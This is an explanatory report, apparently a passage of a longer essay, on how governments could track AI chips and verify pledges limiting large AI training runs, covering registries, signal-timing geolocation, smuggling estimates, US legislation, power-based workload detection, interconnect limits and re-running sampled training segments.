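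Only a few companies handle AI chips early in the supply chain, but many do later. A designer, usually Nvidia, sends its plans to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints many copies of the processor onto each silicon wafer. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one package using a process called CoWoS. Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, describes this process as the sharpest supply bottleneck in AI hardware. Server makers install the finished chips, commonly eight to a server, and sell the servers to cloud companies, AI developers or distributors.

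| Stage | Main firms | What they could record |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Chips ordered, and each chip's digital identity |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Wafers processed for each customer |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold, and to whom |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Gigabyte | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it |
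| Resale | Many distributors | Each change of owner |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, AI developers | Chips that arrive, fail or leave |

Inspectors could check these records against one another. An H100 carries five working stacks of memory, so if memory makers sold five million stacks for H100s, roughly a million of the chips should exist. A designer that wanted to hide 100,000 chips would need its suppliers to falsify their books too. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is probably the best point to start following individual chips, because the processor is of little use before then and the finished chip can go anywhere.

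Tracking gets harder once chips leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. An accurate count at the factory also does little good if the customer is a front company. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

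### A registry and its gaps

A chip registry lists AI chips with their serial numbers, owners and addresses, and sellers and buyers update it whenever a chip changes hands. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a worldwide registry and identity checks on buyers in its plan for a "pause button" on AI training. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests a smaller step in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls, could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

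Inspectors would compare the chips listed in a registry with the chips they found on site. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, is an example of the discrepancies they might find. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of roughly 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. An inspector couldn't learn from the count where the missing chips are, but would know how many to look for and whom to ask.

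Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that during inspections "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". But Megaspeed kept receiving chips, according to Bloomberg's findings, relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other Nvidia customers apparently supplied them, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire). A registry that covered resales could have exposed this within weeks if the resellers reported honestly, whereas journalists took more than a year.

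### Timing a chip's reply

Registry entries can be false or out of date, so inspectors need a way to check them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise and two colleagues, compares physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by post, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal timing met all the criteria, which included accuracy and security against tampering.

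The timing method has four steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip must be within about 100 km of the server. (Radio signals are faster, so a cautious inspector might allow 150 km.) Each further millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance, even if the chip spent that time computing the signature. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

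The method can prove that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shanghai, or it might be in Singapore on a slow connection. Chips in northern Vietnam would need a server nearby to prove they are not in China, because the border is so close.

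A fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's secret key answered from nearby. If somebody extracted the key, the check would be worthless. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not answer, which is a reason to send an inspector but not proof of smuggling.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

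*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated the signal timing method on H100s. To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In every one, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The researchers recommend using timing to generate leads and inspections to follow them up. They also think that the serious limitations of timing have had too little attention.

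CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, and an independent operator to run the servers that do the checking. Using an independent operator seems wise, because a chip designer that ran the system would have to report its own customers.

### What Washington has done

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose signal timing or accept periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could clear a site before the auditors arrived. Congress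 could fix this by requiring visits at random or at very short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff seem to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said they responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia now has its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that the company had deployed it to detect and prevent smuggling, but he did not say how many chips use it or whether anyone outside Nvidia can see the results.

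The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales but would not by itself locate any chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The other two are apparently the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so all three have a good chance of becoming law, though none had by 5 December.

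The Commerce Department has already tightened its own rules. McGuire reports that since 16 November exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rule bars Chinese customers from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy.

These measures all concern exported chips, so none would track chips in places such as Texas and Virginia. Checking a pledge by American labs would depend mostly on tracking these. If the United States wanted China to join an agreement, the Chinese government would surely ask for a count of those chips too.

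### Smuggling as a test

The best evidence on how well governments can follow AI chips comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They used simple methods, such as shell companies and shipments labelled as tea or toys. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the US Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

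The research group Epoch AI published a higher estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate was that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged were missing or diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed. The first assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggled computing power, a rate Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion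 and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics offer a separate check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a $3.2 billion gap needs explaining.

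The number of smuggled chips is large enough to matter for a pledge. If the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate were all equivalent to H100s and ran together at 40% utilisation, they would do 5.6 × 10^19 useful FLOP a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 21 days. But the estimate covers several kinds of chip, and Epoch AI converts it to about 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 28 days. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's own estimate would need between four and five days.

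Smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. One of the larger known orders was for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A cluster of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but 12 days to perform 10^24, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A state that wanted a secret frontier project would have to collect chips from dozens of such buyers, which would give investigators more chances to notice it.

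Prosecutors have caught some large schemes, though usually after chips had left the country. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over servers made by Supermicro. The defendants allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth to a front company and misled inspectors, and the indictment says that at least $510 million worth reached China. One defendant, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In a separate case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company over $300 million of servers, according to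 Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. These devices can reveal a smuggling route without anyone's cooperation, but only if investigators already suspect the shipment.

Nvidia once played down smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" after restricted chips turned up at a state-owned telephone company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But on 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could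 stop smuggling alone.

Senators also asked how many chips Megaspeed had received. McGuire, who follows China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called Huang's answers evasive and considers the number of diverted chips the most important open question. In a private interview with House investigators that week, Huang had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Whether Huang was unable or unwilling to answer, inspectors cannot rely on a seller's memory to track chips.

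Chips were hard to track in these cases because the agency responsible was underfunded and worked without a compulsory registry or location checks, and because selling the chips is legal once they are in China. Under a treaty, Beijing would be looking for the chips as well. But most known smugglers were traders and shell companies, and a government that wanted to cheat would be harder to catch because it could use its customs service and its spies.

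Monitoring a pledge would also require a higher success rate than enforcing export controls. Feldgoise says that export control enforcement cannot prevent all smuggling and aims to disrupt the large rings. Disrupting those rings could still hold back China's AI industry, but a single large hidden cluster could defeat a pledge. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to cheat, a 25% chance of detection after the fact would deter the developer only if the penalty were at least 24, more than twice the value of cheating.

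### Chips already sold, and chips made in China

A registry that starts at the factory misses every chip already shipped. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If an inventory found 99% of them, someone who gathered the remaining 220,000 in one place could still reach 10^26 FLOP in 13 days. New production will eventually far exceed the old stock, but the old chips will keep working for years.

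Owners could install location software on many existing chips, since the timing method works on H100s. Honest owners might do so in return for permission to import more chips, and CNAS has proposed a condition of this kind for buyers abroad. Smugglers would not install the software. As worded, the Chip Security Act covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect, so it would not apply to a chip that stays where it is.

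Chips made in China are harder to track. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. American law cannot make either company report to a registry, and the chips don't have to respond to an American server. In 2025 CNAS could find only two notable models trained on Chinese chips, out of 22 developed entirely in China, but that proportion has probably risen.

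The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, among other tools, to limit Chinese chip production. This might leave future inspectors with fewer chips to find, but it would not help them trace those chips. It could also make cooperation less likely. In July, Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Inspectors would need China's consent to count chips at its factories, and the United States would probably have to admit inspectors to its own factories in return.

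### Finding a site from outside

If some chips are missing from the records, inspectors have to look for the sites that use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would combine several methods, including power monitoring, public information, intelligence and whistleblowers. How well each works depends mainly on the size of the site. The table uses the same assumptions as before and leaves out cooling power.

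| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 10 months | 79 years |

An H100 and its share of the server draw about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 H100s uses as much as a small city. A power company would know about the site. Satellite images would show the building, the electrical substation and the cooling equipment, and infrared images might show the heat. Independent researchers already use satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of the largest American data centres.

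A site with 10,000 chips uses about as much power as a fair-sized factory. It would still show up in the power company's records, but so would many factories, and a satellite image might not be enough to tell them apart. A site with 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building and use no more power than a large hospital, so it might not be noticeable from space.

Purchase records can reveal some sites that satellites would miss. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation involving a former Megaspeed executive, traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. If each held eight chips, the servers would draw only about 4 megawatts in total. Journalists can also learn of sites before the chips arrive, as when Quartz reported on Chinese companies' plans to put more than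 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts.

But those buyers had little reason to hide from their own government, and more secretive ones would leave fewer records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips bought by universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments. Together they were worth about $15 million, less than 1% of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

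Using several methods together improves the chance of finding a hidden site. If power records, satellite images, purchase records and whistleblowers each had an independent 40% chance of revealing a site, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. But a government hiding a site would try to defeat all four at once, so the real chance would be lower.

Whistleblowers may be the best hope for finding medium-sized sites. Even a 10,000-chip project needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could reveal it. CNAS wants Congress to pay people who report export violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for securities fraud under a programme that has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Rewards would work better against companies than against states, which can threaten their staff with prison. The Soviet germ weapons programme went unproven for years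 despite its huge staff.

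## Whether reports and inspections can show what chips are doing

A registry can show that a building in Texas holds 100,000 chips, but not whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. A visit might not show this either, because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Inspectors have to ask the owner what the chips are doing and then find ways to test the answer.

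### What the law makes developers declare

Several governments have required developers to report on their largest models, usually above a threshold in FLOP.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company declares, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Training above 10^26 operations, or owning a very large cluster | Training plans, security measures and safety test results, to the Commerce Department | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
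| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | That a model has passed or will pass the threshold, to the European Commission within two weeks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB-53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework and model reports, to the public; serious incidents, to the state's emergency office | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
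| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Safety framework, to the public; serious incidents, to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Proposed US rule for cloud companies (January 2024) | A foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks | The customer's identity and the training run, to the Commerce Department | Fines or prison | Not adopted |

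Only the American order, the European act and the proposed cloud rule call for information about training runs themselves. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers their laws cover, and then require safety documents and incident reports from those developers. A company could obey both laws without telling either state how large its latest training run was or when it began.

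The 2023 order came closest to what a pledge would need. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that developers above the threshold also had to report their cybersecurity and risk management practices. Congress has not replaced the order. The European fine is the only one in the table large enough to worry a frontier developer. It could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, compared with $1 million in California.

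Cloud companies could help check developers' reports because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days can do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it spent the whole time training, it could not plausibly claim to have stayed well under the European threshold. But a developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them knows the total. Some developers, including Google, also own their data centres, so no independent company has records of their chip use.

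All these reports come from the company that has the most to gain from a false one. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid notifying the European Commission by falsely recording 9 × 10^24. The Commission can demand documents and test models, but it would first need a reason to suspect the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. California's SB-53 dropped the third-party safety assessment that an earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of safety testing.

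### What a false declaration could hide

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the inspectors' job into four claims to confirm:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work kept the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

A cheat will choose the lie least likely to be noticed. If inspectors would catch 95% of lies about three of these claims and 30% of lies about the fourth, a well-informed cheat faces a 30% chance of being caught. Chip tracking addresses the claim about undeclared clusters. The other three claims concern chips that inspectors can reach.

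Inspectors do not have to check every chip or record. If a fraction f of the records is false and they pick s at random, the chance that every one they pick is honest is (1 − f)^s. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million records as for a hundred thousand.

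The formula assumes that every illicit chip or false record is on the list inspectors sample from, and that they recognise it when they see it. If they recognise only half of the false records they pick, the same 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has left the illicit chips off the list, no number of checks will find them.

### Inspectors on site

Governments could begin physical inspections immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, describes international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Inspectors can also confirm that a chip is switched off, which is about the easiest claim to check. A company that promised to stop all AI work could prove it this way. But a pledge not to build superintelligence would normally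 let a company keep serving customers, so most of its chips would stay on.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring chips in use with a combination of inspectors, cameras and security features in the chips. It also suggests restricting the numerical precision of some chips, which would make AI work easier to tell from other scientific computing. Inspections could vary by site, depending on how likely the site was to do AI work and how sensitive it was for national security.

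Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, but are unsure how effective they would be, because people who know about a violation may stay loyal to their employer or lie well.

Inspectors may learn things their hosts would prefer to keep secret, such as a building's layout or equipment. For this reason, nuclear inspectors have long worked with escorts from the host country. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, advises states to keep AI facilities away from advanced military equipment now so that they can admit inspectors later.

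### Reading the power supply

Training draws power in a recognisable pattern. In each step, the chips run the model on some data, work out how each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the errors, and then adjust the weights. Working out these contributions takes about twice as much computation as running the model, and answering a customer only requires running it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the adjustment stood out most. The chip's power dips briefly during the adjustment, probably because memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does.

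Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. The most successful disguise made small adjustments to a few extra weights between long stretches of real inference. Software trained on the other three disguises detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

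Rahman and Tajdari used the counters built into Nvidia chips, which record measurements such as power, temperature and memory use. With one reading a second, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine kinds of chip. On the hardest disguised work, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when their software had not seen the disguise before. The counters need no new equipment, but an owner who controls the software could send inspectors fake readings. Preventing this would require secure hardware.

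Both methods depend partly on guessing how a cheat might behave. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained software to recognize only permitted work on one chip and to raise an alarm at anything else. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

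The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the owner's chip. Kimpson slipped 18 five-second stretches of training into a reference set of 340, or about 90 seconds in half an hour, and the monitor then failed to detect one form of hidden training. It raised no alarm during permitted work either, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

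These results are still an advance. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. By November, researchers had done so on several kinds of chip.

### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a big job, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single power meter could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with them.

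In simulations, software that followed this rhythm caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An inspector who watched continuously would get about three false alarms a day at that rate, so it would be better to judge from a longer period. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings. A full day's readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

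A developer breaking its pledge might think a superintelligence was worth the extra computing, but it would need two or three times as many chips, or more time, and either would increase its chances of being found. However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their method works only when the chips train in step with one another, and it can give false alarms when other work has a regular rhythm.

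Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner could do the declared work unusually efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, and the meter would show the expected total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured these effects on Nvidia A100 chips (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. One schedule they examined could hide work equal to at least 41% of that capacity.

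Stricter conditions, such as letting inspectors repeat the declared work at a known voltage and speed, reduced the upper limit to 5.9%. A hundred thousand H100s at full speed can perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, so if the A100 figure also held for them, the owner might still hide up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month. This is well below the threshold in the old American order, but 15 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Power accounting is therefore better suited to a pledge with a high limit.

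Meters can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of AI models. A slow meter on the building's power supply would probably expose less than a fast probe on each chip, which is another reason to prefer the slow meter where it is accurate enough.

### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of watching for them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups can still serve customers over the slow links, because text takes up little space, but they can't easily train a large model together, because they would have to exchange an enormous amount of data at every step.

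Suppose a group of chips writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. With the packaging that Cankaya and colleagues describe, each token takes about 200 bytes, so the group needs a link of 20 megabytes a second. To train a trillion-weight model with other groups, at two bytes per weight, it might have to send 2 terabytes after every step. That would take about 28 hours over that link, and a large run has tens of thousands of steps. A single group could still train a model by itself, but 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 62 years to reach 10^26.

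Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to see the cables and keep watching them, but not see any code, so the owner would reveal few secrets. The main threat is better methods of training across distant sites. If a developer could cut the traffic between groups a thousandfold, the 28 hours would shrink to 100 seconds. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which training across many sites loses little efficiency. Slow links would also hinder legitimate services that handle video or other large files.

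Inspectors can use the links as a source of evidence too. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The gateway removes details in which the owner could hide a message, such as unused fields and the exact timing of each packet.
2. It computes a hash of the remaining data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal what the data was.
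3. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same result.

The gateway should make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training run itself. The owner can monitor the line to the inspectors and confirm that it carries only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The design still depends on guards or cameras to ensure that no other cable or transmitter leaves the site. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

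### Re-running part of a training run

The most thorough check would be to repeat a developer's training run, but this would cost as much as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes repeating small parts of it:

1. At random times, each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory and records a hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
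3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and collect the recorded hashes.
4. The developer loads the real transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes.
5. The cluster picks pairs of neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them, and checks that it arrives at nearly the same weights.
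6. If the transcript passes, the cluster tests whether the run kept the rules.

The repetition could take little computing power. If the developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could do in about nine days. By the sampling formula, this would give a 95% chance of catching a transcript in which 1% of the segments are false, if each false segment failed the test.

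Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If the world had 10 million H100s, about 6,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would need about 77,000. (A saved copy is incriminating only if the run had already passed the limit, so the figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit.)

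The number of inspections needed grows as the stock of chips grows and as the limit falls. With the 22 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025, enforcing MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 million inspections a year. Shavit assumes that an inspector can handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would require up to 1,700 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

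The scheme is not ready. Two runs of the same training code give slightly different results because of hardware noise, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, and a cheater could exploit that tolerance. Researchers have forged transcripts that passed earlier versions of the test, and Baker and colleagues still listed such forgeries as an open problem in 2025. Many older chips also lack the security features that the first step requires.

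The developer's secrets would be at risk mainly outside the trusted cluster. The cluster needs to report only whether each test passed, and 300 yes-or-no answers reveal very little about a one-terabyte model. But the developer has to store many full copies of its model until the inspectors finish, and a thief who stole the last copy would have the model itself.

### Equipment that both sides have examined

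Meters, gateways and trusted clusters are useful only if nobody has tampered with them. Both sides worry about this, because the owner could alter the readings and the inspectors could have hidden a transmitter inside the equipment.

Security features inside AI chips would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing, but companies have struggled to make these features secure. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Researchers at RAND and Oxford therefore see advantages in devices separate from the chips, which can be much simpler. Harack and colleagues think some of these devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install.

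The devices could sit in tamper-evident enclosures, which nobody can open without leaving a mark. Before using them, the two governments could agree on a single published design, watch the factory make the devices, scan each one, and take a random sample apart. If 1% of the devices were doctored, dismantling 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only one device in 10,000 was doctored, a sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time. Missing one would hardly matter to the inspectors, who would lose sight of a few chips, but it might matter a great deal to the chips' owner, because one hidden transmitter could be enough to leak a valuable model.

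A more ambitious version would put an AI chip and a secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if someone tries to break in. The processor could record the AI chip's work or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely about how hard it would be to build verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

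Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. An agreement among American companies might need less effort, because courts could punish tampering and none of the companies has the resources of a hostile state.

### When running a model is part of training it

Reinforcement learning makes it much harder to tell training from inference. It works in a loop:

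1. The model attempts a task many times, for example by writing and testing a computer program.
2. Another program scores the attempts.
3. The chips adjust the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.
4. The new weights go back to the chips that make the attempts.

The first step is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. A developer could do it in a separate building, where every sensor would correctly show the chips running a model, not training one. Slow links between the buildings would perhaps be only a small obstacle, because the model's attempts leave as text and only the new weights have to come in. A terabyte of weights would take about 14 hours at 20 megabytes a second, so the developer could still update the model daily.

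Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with training disguised as occasional small adjustments between long stretches of inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks a lot like this. Their 97% accuracy may not apply to reinforcement learning, because their recordings of undisguised training covered three other methods. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pretraining and warned that agreements might later have to cover inference and post-training. A pledge made today would already need to cover both, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

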